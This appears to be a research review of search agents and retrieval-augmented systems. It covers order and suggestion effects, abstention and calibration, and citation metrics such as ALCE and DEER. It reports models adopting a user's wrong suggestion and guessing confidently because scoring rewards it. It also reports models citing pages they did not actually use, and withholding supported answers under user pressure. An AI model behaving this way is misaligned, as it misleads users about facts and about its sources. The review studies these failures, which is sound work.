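Putting the wrong document first made every model with reliable data adopt the wrong answer more often. The increase was 7.6 points for GLM-5, 26.0 for Claude Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.0 for MiniMax M2.5. When the agents received all the evidence in full at the start instead of searching for it, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models.

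Agents did not always open the second document. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 runs. It never adopted the wrong answer in those 58 runs, but did so in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 runs and still chose the wrong answer in 69% of them.

The limit on tool calls may explain Sol's result. The agents had only three calls, enough to search once and read two documents. An agent that read both sides had one document for each answer and couldn't look for a third, so it may have used position to break the tie. There was no tie in the version without searching, where three documents supported the right answer and two supported the wrong one. GLM-5 had the smallest effect, mainly because it declined to choose in 89% of runs.

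The effect was much weaker in the study by Zhu and colleagues, where moving planted documents from the front of the search results to the back hardly changed how often agents adopted the documents' false conclusions. Those agents ran full research tasks and had many chances to read further down the list, so the small search budget could explain much of the difference.

An earlier version of Xiao and Yu's test gives some support for the budget explanation. There, an agent could exceed the limit of three calls by making several at once. The order effect for Claude Opus 5 was 7.0 points in that version and 36.0 points once the limit applied to every call. But no other model's effect rose by more than about five points, so this evidence comes from one model.

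The studies also differed in what else the agents could find. Xiao and Yu put a contradicting document on the same page, so the order of the two could affect which one the agent accepted. Zhu and colleagues planted claims that few other pages would contradict, so order could make little difference. Giving the same agents budgets of 3, 10 and 30 calls on the same result pages would show how much the budget matters.

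Asking a model why it relied on one page rather than another may not reveal the reason. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found that when models answer from groups of documents, their explanations are unfaithful, meaning they do not reflect what produced the answer.

### Does a failed search keep an agent on the wrong track?

A wrong belief can also lead an agent into a fruitless line of search. Xiao and Yu tested whether agents abandon such a line by starting them with a record of ten earlier searches. One question asked which organisation the curator of a fictional event had founded. The earlier searches were about the event's organising committee, which was unrelated to the answer, while the right route went through one of the event's delegations. For comparison, other runs began with a record of the same length about neutral documents.

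With no earlier record, all nine models switched to the right route in every run. Compared with the neutral record, the dead-end record lowered the switching rate by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven models and had no detectable effect on MiniMax M2.5. Qwen3-Next was far more sensitive, switching in 87% of runs after the neutral record but only 23.5% after the dead-end one. Most of Qwen3-Next's drop therefore came from the record's content, with a small part due to its length.

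Describing the earlier work as the agent's own rather than another assistant's made no detectable difference. The agents therefore don't seem to persist with a failing plan because they feel responsible for it, as people often do. The result also suggests that an agent in a team could get stuck on another agent's failed search as easily as on its own.

### Can an instruction undo the damage?

Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six of the models, again with a user who suggested the wrong author. One was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering. The other was to open at least one source for each candidate the agent had seen. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

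| Model | Effect of the wrong suggestion | Added effect of "search for evidence against" | Added effect of "read both sides" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling Sol to look for counter-evidence recovered nearly everything it had lost, which fits the diagnosis that its queries caused the loss. Reading both sides helped less, probably because an agent can't open a source for a candidate that its search never returned.

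GLM-5 improved by 30.1 points although it opened counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often, so the instruction must have mainly changed how it used the evidence. MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence 7.0 points more often but became less accurate. One possible reason is that an agent that has already found the right answer would also follow the instruction and look for the documents that name the wrong author. Xiao and Yu did not test this, and they describe the instruction experiments as exploratory.

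Instructions also had mixed effects without search. Liu and colleagues told the Chinese models they tested to judge the facts independently of the user's belief. Accuracy rose by up to 7.2 points for Qwen but did not improve for DeepSeek or Doubao, and some right answers became "uncertain". Developers therefore need to test such an instruction on the model they use, and to measure how often the model is right as well as how often it agrees with the user.

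### Do users prefer answers that look well sourced?

If preference training rewards whatever people like, it also matters which citations they like. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from people who compared two anonymous answers to their own question from models with web search. Between March and May 2025, the site gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models.

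The team used a statistical model of the votes to estimate how each feature of an answer related to its chance of winning. A positive coefficient means answers with more of that feature won more often. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. Citing Wikipedia had a small negative coefficient (−0.071), while citing social media had a small positive one (0.057).

For about 800 of the conversations, the team also had a language model check whether each cited page supported its claim. Users favoured answers with more citations about as strongly when the citations were irrelevant (coefficient 0.273) as when they supported the claims (0.285).

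Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, so the irrelevant citations may not be why people voted for those answers. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also be longer or cover more of the question. But probably few users opened the links, and someone who doesn't open a link can't tell a supporting page from an irrelevant one.

A reward model trained on votes like these could learn to favour answers with citations, whether or not the citations support the text, much as it can learn to favour answers that agree with the user. With both tendencies, the system could give the driver an answer that agrees with her figure of 30 days and includes several links, none of which gives the current rule.

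## Why do these systems answer confidently when they should abstain?

If none of the retrieved pages gives the city's current appeal period, a good system abstains by telling the driver that it could not find the deadline. She then has to make a phone call to find out, but if the system confidently answers "You have 30 days" and is wrong, she could miss her chance to appeal.

### Wrong, confident and badly calibrated

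One answer can be wrong, and it can be wrong and confident, but calibration is a property of many answers. It is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and states its confidence each time:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 70% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% |

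The system gives 37 wrong answers and assigns 95% confidence to 15 of them. Good calibration would reduce these confident errors but not eliminate them, since a perfectly calibrated system that assigns 95% confidence to 60 answers still gets about three of them wrong. The last row is perfectly calibrated even though it has the largest share of wrong answers.

These gaps are commonly summarized by the expected calibration error, which *NOVA* (2026), a study of confidence in RAG systems, describes as the average discrepancy between confidence and accuracy. Here the gaps are 20, 20 and 0 points, and their average, weighted by the number of answers, is 16. A low error doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If the system gave 63% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but the driver couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *NOVA* therefore also uses AUROC,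 the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one.

### The incentive to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers train and grade models in ways that reward guessing. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

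"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins its explanation with pretraining. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so the model can't reliably tell a true birthday from a false one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper's analysis predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for an abstention. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

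Kalai and colleagues propose charging for wrong answers and stating the charge in the instructions. Let t be the confidence above which a model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, apparently a slip.)

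A model can follow this rule and still lose points if its confidence is badly calibrated. At t = 0.9, the system in the table would answer the 60 questions where its stated confidence is 95%. It would earn 45 points for the right answers and lose 135 for the wrong ones, so it would score higher if it abstained on every question.

### Is the scoring really to blame?

The argument shows which strategy earns the most points, but it doesn't measure how much of the problem comes from the scoring. Vempala, a co-author of the paper, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model may give a false answer because it can't recall the fact or because its training rewarded guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them by experiment.

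A language model always has to produce some continuation, and *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that it has no internal mechanism for withholding one, so rewards can change the style of its output but not the need to produce it. But "I don't know" is also a continuation. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of work by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. It is harder to establish whether a model's abstentions depend on what it knows.

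Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this without search on 12 checkpoints of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), using short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. When the instructions stated the scoring rule with t = 0.75, every checkpoint scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", and average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. The models could evidently abstain, but the threshold t had almost no effect on how often they did. With the extra line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more, yet abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

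Models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't fully explain why they answer when they should abstain. In a separate test, Moon told each model the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the probability threshold for answering) to 1 (following it exactly), the models averaged 0.037. A model that shifts gradually from abstaining to answering, instead of switching at the threshold, would also score below 1, but Moon's example of such a model still scores 0.22.

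Larger models attempt an answer more often. Moon describes a later case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold t rose. All four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9. Stating the penalty in the prompt is therefore not enough for current models, though the study didn't test the effect of training models on such scores for years.

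Benchmarks that reward guessing may be one of several causes of overconfidence, because training can create it in other ways. Moon measured the gap between the probability that models gave to their chosen option on multiple-choice questions and how often they were right. This gap was 9.3 points larger after preference training than after instruction tuning. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), suggested that training after pretraining reduces false statements but makes calibration somewhat worse.

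### What does retrieval change?

Kalai and colleagues note that their argument also applies to RAG. Search gives a model more of the facts it needs, so it should have to guess less often, but when the search finds nothing conclusive, a guess still scores at least as well as an abstention.

An agent that can search again has more reason to abstain than a fixed RAG system does. *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark built from novels, explains why in an appendix. Suppose a system gives a right answer 20% of the time after one search. In fixed RAG, its accuracy is 20% whether it guesses wrongly or abstains on the other questions. When an agent abstains, it can search again. If it gives a wrong answer after 5% of searches and otherwise continues, its accuracy approaches 80% (20 right answers for every 5 wrong ones). If it gives a wrong answer after 20% of searches, its accuracy approaches only 50%.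 Premature confidence therefore lowers an agent's accuracy even under ordinary scoring. This calculation assumes an unlimited number of searches, each with the same chance of success. After the last permitted search, a wrong guess lowers accuracy no more than abstaining does.

In *Sufficient Context*, an influential early study, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how retrieved passages affect abstention. They called a set of passages sufficient if it contained enough information for a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer was true. The city's outdated page would count as sufficient because it gives a definite period of 30 days. They classed incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages as insufficient.

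The model Gemini 1.5 Pro did the labelling after seeing one worked example. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. The team then used it on questions from three datasets and found that insufficient passages were common. In Musique, a dataset whose questions require several linked facts, 55.4% of the questions came with passages that didn't contain enough information to answer them.

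The models abstained less often when they had passages:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

These figures include questions whose passages contained the answer, where abstaining less is an improvement. Gemini's 100% is also suspicious. It could presumably have answered some of the questions correctly, so the prompt may have led it to abstain whenever it had no passages. The results for questions with insufficient passages are better evidence of a problem. Every model often answered these questions wrongly when it should have abstained, and across the datasets wrong answers tended to be more common than abstentions. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may raise a model's confidence, whether or not it contains the answer.

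These models are all several generations old, and later work complicates the finding. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models refused more often when every passage was irrelevant, even on questions they could answer without help. Their calibration also worsened. In Fasolino's test, a small Llama model also declined to answer whenever all its passages were irrelevant. The kind of passage may explain the difference. A model can base a guess on a page about parking appeals that omits the deadline, but not on a page about typhoons.

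### How well calibrated are search agents?

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) compared models answering directly with agents that used tools. Web search made the agents more overconfident, whether they were prompted or trained to use it. Code interpreters, which run a program and return its result, made them less overconfident. The paper attributes this difference to the tools' feedback, since a program that fails returns an error but a web search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. The paper that introduced BrowseComp, the set of obscure search questions from which *BrowseComp-Plus* was made, had also reported that search worsened calibration.

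*BrowseConf* (2025) measured how stated confidence related to accuracy on BrowseComp. One of its agents, running on DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 30% of the questions correctly. When it stated a confidence of 90% to 94%, it was right only 53% of the time. Although the agent was badly calibrated, its stated confidence still ranked its answers fairly well. Accuracy was close to zero when stated confidence was below 70%, and more than twice the overall average when it was above 95%.

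Commercial products had similar trouble with *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart:

| Product | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (Deep Search) | 26.0% | 61% |
| Perplexity (Research) | 22.6% | 53% |
| Grok 3 (Research) | 12.9% | 39% |
| Kimi (Deep Think) | 8.0% | 58% |
| DeepSeek (Deep Think) | 7.6% | 65% |

If Doubao was always overconfident when it was miscalibrated, its average stated confidence was as high as about 87%. Grok 3 was right half as often but had a smaller calibration error, so accuracy and calibration don't necessarily improve together. These products date from early 2025, and the questions were extremely hard. A product that is right 8% of the time has to express almost no confidence to be well calibrated, so its calibration error on everyday questions could be much smaller.

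### Six chatbots and the day's news

More recent products do far better on ordinary news questions, as long as the questions are sound. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six commercial chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, the researchers wrote 150 multiple-choice questions about details in that day's reporting from six regional BBC services, such as exact figures, places and named sources. They collected 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions.

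Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for Grok 4 and 93.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. The multiple-choice format helped. Accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower in a parallel test without answer options.

The chatbots' average accuracy was 88.9–91.3% for five of the regional services but 79.3% for the Hindi one, where every chatbot had its worst results. The researchers attribute this gap to search, since the chatbots read Hindi well. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The figure in the BBC's Hindi article was 7%, but a chatbot found 10–12% on an English-language industry site and answered 10%.

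Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 38.8% to chatbots failing to find relevant text and 32.7% to chatbots using a related source with different facts, as in the question about sailors. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer.

These two causes call for different kinds of caution. A chatbot that finds nothing relevant has a clear reason to abstain, but one that finds a plausible figure on an industry site does not, unless it detects that the site isn't reporting the same story. The chatbots gave little or no indication that they had switched sources. The BBC restricts automated access to its site, which put chatbots that comply with those restrictions at a disadvantage. The researchers ran every query from the United States, which may have favoured English-language results.

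#### Questions with a false premise

People often ask questions that contain a mistake. The driver might ask, "What form do I need to appeal within the 30 days?" A good answer would name the form and correct the deadline.

For four days, the researchers tested four chatbots with the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service, changing one detail in each to create a false premise, for instance by attributing a statement to the wrong person. The chatbots had been right 88% to 96% of the time on questions without false premises. On the altered questions, Grok 4 was right 70% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%.

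The researchers also recorded how often each chatbot noticed the false detail:

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Gave the right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |

Detecting a false premise did not reliably lead to a correct answer. Gemini detected 80% of the false premises but gave a wrong final answer to 45% of the questions, so on at least 25% of the questions it detected the false premise and still answered wrongly. For Claude, the minimum is 32%. Grok often found the right facts but did not detect that the question contradicted them.

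The test probably used about 100 questions, at the audit's usual rate of 25 a day, so the nine-point gap between Gemini and Claude could be due to chance. The gap between Grok and GPT-5 is much too large to be due to chance. A wrong final answer with a clear warning about the premise would also harm a user less than one without, but both count the same in the accuracy score.

### What does abstention cost?

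A system can always avoid wrong answers by answering fewer questions. Researchers call the share it answers its coverage. Applying different cut-offs to the system in the first table shows the cost:

| Minimum confidence for an answer | Coverage | Right, among answers given | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63% | 0 of 63 |
| 70% | 80% | 69% | 8 of 63 (13%) |
| 95% | 60% | 75% | 18 of 63 (29%) |

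When a system abstains at low confidence, the number of right answers it loses depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The DeepSeek agent in *BrowseConf* was hardly ever right when its confidence was below 70%, so it could have abstained in all those cases and lost almost no right answers.

Instructing a model to abstain is the easiest remedy, but it can suppress many correct answers. When Moon required an answer to all 1,000 questions, the checkpoints got 35% to 61% right. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, they answered only about 9%. Even if all of those answers were right, a model that could answer 35% correctly would lose about three-quarters of its correct answers.

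The effect of an instruction also varies between models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to abstain on four-option questions when their confidence fell below a stated threshold. A prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Some paraphrases of the prompt worked much better. GPT-4o abstained too often. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

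A RAG system that abstained whenever its retrieved passages were insufficient would discard many good answers. Joren and colleagues found that the leading models they tested answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of those answers came from training, some from lucky guesses, and some from combining a partial passage with what the model had learned in training. The system would also still give confident answers based on false or outdated pages.

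An alternative method combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence. A small statistical model used both to predict whether an answer was wrong, and the system abstained when the risk was too high. On one dataset, HotpotQA, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's share of right answers by more than 5% compared with using confidence alone, when both methods answered about 70% of questions and declined the rest. It gave Gemma 27B no benefit on Musique, where that model was right only 18.4% of the time.

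Moon's results suggest that such external checks need data from the setting where people will use them. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and applied the threshold outside the model, so raising the threshold could never produce more answers. At t = 0.5, this method scored better than the "I abstain" line. But when Moon set the conversion on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the method scored worse than that line at t = 0.75. A check tuned on encyclopedia questions may likewise fail on questions about parking fines.

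Training models to abstain has had mixed results. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer. Mistral 3 then abstained more but gave fewer right answers, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. In Moon's experiments, a model trained to follow particular thresholds did not consistently follow others. *I-CALM* (2026) lists several newer training methods, including reinforcement learning and special abstention markers. Developers also need to test any method under pressure from users, because gpt-oss withheld answers that were in its passages when a user insisted on a wrong one.

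A hybrid system can also search when its confidence is low. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, on TriviaQA. Retrieving passages for every question raised accuracy by about 18 points, and retrieving them only for the 25% of questions with the lowest confidence raised it by 9. This approach doesn't require the system to abstain, but it can't correct mistakes made with high confidence. If the model has high confidence in its answer that the driver has 30 days, the system won't look for the city's current page.

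## How is citation accuracy measured?

A link beside "You have 21 days" lets the driver check the answer herself, but a citation can be accurate in one respect and inaccurate in another. Each example in this table passes the tests in all the rows above it and fails the test in its own row.

| Question | A citation that fails |
|---|---|
| Does the link exist? | The address leads to "page not found" |
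| Is it the page described? | A link labelled "Parking appeals" opens the city's home page |
| Does the page support the claim? | The page is about parking appeals but gives no deadline |
| Is the support complete? | The page gives 21 days but not the start date that the answer also states |
| Is the source reliable? | A local driver's blog gives the whole rule |
| Did the model use the page? | The model answered from memory, and the system added a link to the city's current page afterwards |

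A citation to the city's outdated page could pass all six tests and still accompany a wrong answer.

Some tools treat these questions separately. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program for scientific manuscripts that checks whether each reference exists and has the right bibliographic details, then whether the cited paper supports the claim. In *DEER*, a benchmark for long research reports, Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) measure how many cited pages their software can open, how many support the text, and how many of the supporting pages come from reliable sources.

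A link may fail to open because it was invented, or because the page has moved, charges for access or blocks automated visitors. DEER counts all of these as errors, so its error figure includes pages that a person could have read. DEER also rates the reliability of each web address as a whole, counting official statistics and academic journals as reliable and personal blogs as unreliable.

Researchers can also compare citations with a fixed list of correct sources, but this gives no credit for good citations that are not on the list. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) tested a model that cites documents from its training without retrieving them. In 7% of examples, the model cited a document that supported its answer but was not the listed one.

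### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, introduced the two measures that most later work builds on. Human annotators read each sentence of an answer along with the pages it cited, and the team calculated:

citation recall = fully supported statements / statements that need a citation

citation precision = (F + P) / N

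N is the number of citations, and F is the number that fully support their statement on their own. P is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. For example, an answer might say that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, citing one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count toward P.

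Precision and recall detect opposite faults. An answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision, while one good citation among twenty uncited claims would give an answer perfect precision and very low recall. Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), where P and R now stand for precision and recall.

Human annotation is slow and expensive. Gao, Yen and colleagues automated it with a benchmark called ALCE, introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). Nine other studies have reused the benchmark, according to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025). ALCE joins all the passages that a sentence cites and uses a natural language inference model to test whether the sentence follows from them. The sentence scores 1 for recall if it does, and 0 otherwise.

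For precision, ALCE treats a citation as irrelevant if two conditions both hold:

- the cited passage does not support the whole sentence on its own
- the sentence's other citations still support it when this one is removed

A citation scores 1 if it is relevant and its sentence has a recall of 1. Two passages that each support the whole sentence therefore both count, even though one would be enough. Gao and colleagues allowed this because people often cite several sources for an important claim.

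The rule is harsher on citations that support only part of a sentence. Suppose the cycling sentence has one link for heart health and two for cholesterol. Removing either cholesterol link leaves the sentence fully supported, so ALCE marks both as irrelevant, although the sentence needs one of them. Liu and colleagues' formula counts all three links as correct. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) redefines precision so that it doesn't penalise extra supporting citations. *ALiiCE* (2024) instead divides sentences into claims, because a citation can support the claim beside it and still fail ALCE's test against the whole sentence.

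High citation scores don't guarantee a useful answer. Gao and colleagues found that a system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the first passage it retrieves and citing it, so they also measure correctness and fluency. Liu and colleagues found that commercial products whose citations were more precise tended to give answers that seemed less helpful, and suspected this was because those products copied more closely from their sources.

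### Ten claims and several possible scores

Suppose a research report for the driver makes ten claims about parking fines, all of which need a citation.

| Claims | Citations | What the pages support | Supported claims | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | One each | The whole claim | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | Two | One supports the whole claim, the other none of it | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
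| 6 | Two | Each supports half, and together they support all of it | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 7–8 | One each | None of the claim | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 9 | One | The link is dead | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 10 | None | – | 0 of 1 | – |
| Total | 11 | | 6 of 10 | 7 of 11 |

Citation recall is 60% and citation precision is 64%, and ALCE's rule gives the same result. But if claim 6 had a third link that supported the same half of the claim as one of its existing links, precision would rise to 8 in 12 (67%) under Liu and colleagues' formula and fall to 6 in 12 (50%) under ALCE's.

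The scores also depend on what the evaluator leaves out. An evaluator might exclude a dead link because the page may have worked when the system read it. A program that checks only sentences with citation markers skips claim 10. If claims 7 and 8 are statistics attributed to long documents, the evaluator might drop them as too hard to judge.

| Left out of the count | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
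| Nothing | 6/10 = 60% | 7/11 = 64% |
| The uncited claim | 6/9 = 67% | 7/11 = 64% |
| The claim with the dead link | 6/9 = 67% | 7/10 = 70% |
| The two hard claims | 6/8 = 75% | 7/9 = 78% |
| All four claims | 6/6 = 100% | 7/8 = 88% |

The same report can therefore score anywhere from 60% to 100% for recall. A published score means little unless the evaluator also says how many claims they excluded and why they excluded each one.

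Evaluators also disagree about which sentences need a citation. Liu and colleagues included every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a study of answers based on long documents, gives uncited introductions, transitions and summaries a full recall score of 1 instead of leaving them out. Five such sentences would raise the example report's recall from 60% to 73% (11 of 15) without adding any supported facts.

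The score also depends on how much text counts as one claim. Suppose a sentence gives the right deadline but the wrong start date, and its source supports only the deadline. The sentence scores 0 under Liu and colleagues' definition and 0.5 in LongCite, which gives partial credit. If the evaluator splits it into two claims, the deadline passes and the start date fails. *PaperTrail* (2026) shows how much the splitting can vary. Its software found 88% of the claims that people had marked in a set of biomedical texts, but only 63% of the claims it extracted matched theirs. Most of the unmatched claims were valid, and often they didn't match because the software had divided a sentence that the annotators treated as one claim.

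### How an automatic check works

DEER's checking system shows what happens between a finished report and a score. GPT-5 mini does most of the work, in five steps.

**1. The model splits the report into claims.** It receives the whole report for context but extracts claims from only 20 sentences at a time. It divides sentences that make several claims. In a test, people extracted 728 claims from two reports, and the model's claims covered 91% of them.

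**2. Decide which claims need a source.** The model sorts the claims into six types:

| Type | Description | Example | Checked against a source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | Solar cells exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories [1] | Yes |
| B | Relies on a citation in the same section | The increase comes from layering different materials | Yes |
| C | Relies on a citation in an earlier section | Higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need | Yes |
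| D | Restates the report's structure or content | This report reviewed recent advances | No |
| E | Needs no citation | Photosynthesis turns light into chemical energy | No |
| F | Needs a source but has none | The panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane | No |

This step is less reliable than the first. The model had an F1 of 79 out of 100 for separating types A to C from the rest. A mistake here changes which claims the score covers.

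**3. Match claims to citations.** In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, only 62.5% of the claims of types A to C had their own citation. When a claim has none, the model identifies the earlier sentence that the claim depends on and uses that sentence's citations. The team estimates that this extends the check to about 91% of claims of these types. In a test on 131 claims, the method found about 74% of the correct citations, and about 71% of the citations it assigned were right. Collecting every citation near the claim found up to 93% of the correct ones, but only 56% of those collected were right.

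A wrongly borrowed citation is unlikely to make a false claim pass, because the page still has to support the claim. But it can make a well-supported claim fail if the model checks the claim against the wrong page.

**4. Fetch the source.** The software downloads each cited page, converts it to text, and cuts the text into passages of about 1,000 tokens. It keeps the two that best match the claims it is checking, which can discard the passage that supports a claim. Using selected passages instead of the full text lowered the cost from $3.46 to $0.95 per 1,000 claims and the checker's F1 from 91.6 to 87.3.

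**5. Test for support.** The model judge labels each claim as supported, contradicted, not supported or impossible to check. A claim need not match the source's wording to be supported. For example, a page that reports an efficiency of 46.2% supports the claim that efficiency exceeded 45%.

The software then calculates several scores, including "claim factuality", the share of type A to C claims that their sources support. Like the "factual accuracy" item in Anthropic's rubric, it measures support rather than truth. It also leaves out type F claims, so in the ten-claim example, where claim 10 would be type F, the score would be 6 out of 9. DEER also reports the share of all claims that fall into types A to C, which claim 10 would lower from 100% to 90%. Readers need both figures because a report could improve the first by leaving its weakest claims unsourced.

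### Did the model use the page it cites?

A cited page can support a claim that the model took from somewhere else. For example, a model may answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a retrieved page containing that fact. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They consider a citation faithful only if the model had the document, the document supports the statement and the document influenced what the model wrote.

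Systems that write the answer first and look for sources afterwards cannot meet the last condition. Gao and colleagues tested such a system on ambiguous factual questions: ChatGPT answered without seeing any passages, and the software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers contained nearly as many of the expected facts as answers written from retrieved passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but their citation recall was much lower (26.7% against 73.6%).

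Citations added after an answer is written can be as accurate as those written with it. In LongCite, the model GLM-4 read a long document and answered, then added citations in a separate step. Its average citation F1 was 65.8, compared with 65.4 when it wrote the answer and citations together, which also made its answers slightly less correct. The links that Anthropic's research system adds to a finished report may likewise lead to good evidence, but readers can't tell from them which page the writing agent relied on.

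Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model chooses citations by matching words. They gave Command R+, a model trained for RAG, questions that people had typed into Google. The model answered each question from five Wikipedia passages and cited them. The team then added a short cited phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage where it had no relevant context. If the model cited the altered passage for the same phrase when it answered again, it had probably matched the words without checking what the passage said about them.

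This happened in 12% of cases when the altered passage was random, 57% when it was relevant to the question but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases where the new answer contained the same phrase.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their test supports a narrower claim. The 57% is the rate at which the model cited passages designed to mislead it. The model could have taken its answer from a genuine passage and then added a bad extra citation. The results are good evidence that one model often cited a passage because it contained the right words, and weaker evidence that the model's answers came from memory. The team acknowledges that the analysis is limited and that adding text could change how the model reaches its answer.

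Another approach removes evidence instead of adding it. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) applied this to a system that reviews money-laundering alerts. When an important piece of evidence is removed, a model that relied on it should change its explanation and citations. Ordinary RAG scored 0.57 on this test, and a version with extra checks on how the evidence affected its decisions scored 0.76. Removal also has a weakness, because if two pages both give the 21-day deadline, removing either one won't change the answer, even if the model used the removed page.

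### How often do model judges agree with people?

In LongCite, Zhang and colleagues had people, GPT-4o and ALCE's method score the same answers. The first two columns of figures give the scores for one model, LongCite-8B. The other two show how often each automatic method agreed with people across three models, on 1,064 statements and 909 citations. The figures in brackets are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

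| Grader | Citation recall | Citation precision | Agreement on recall | Agreement on precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.6% | 88.9% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 79.7% | 80.2% (0.59) | 88.8% (0.66) |
| ALCE | 59.6% | 39.5% | 64.7% (0.25) | 47.4% (0.15) |

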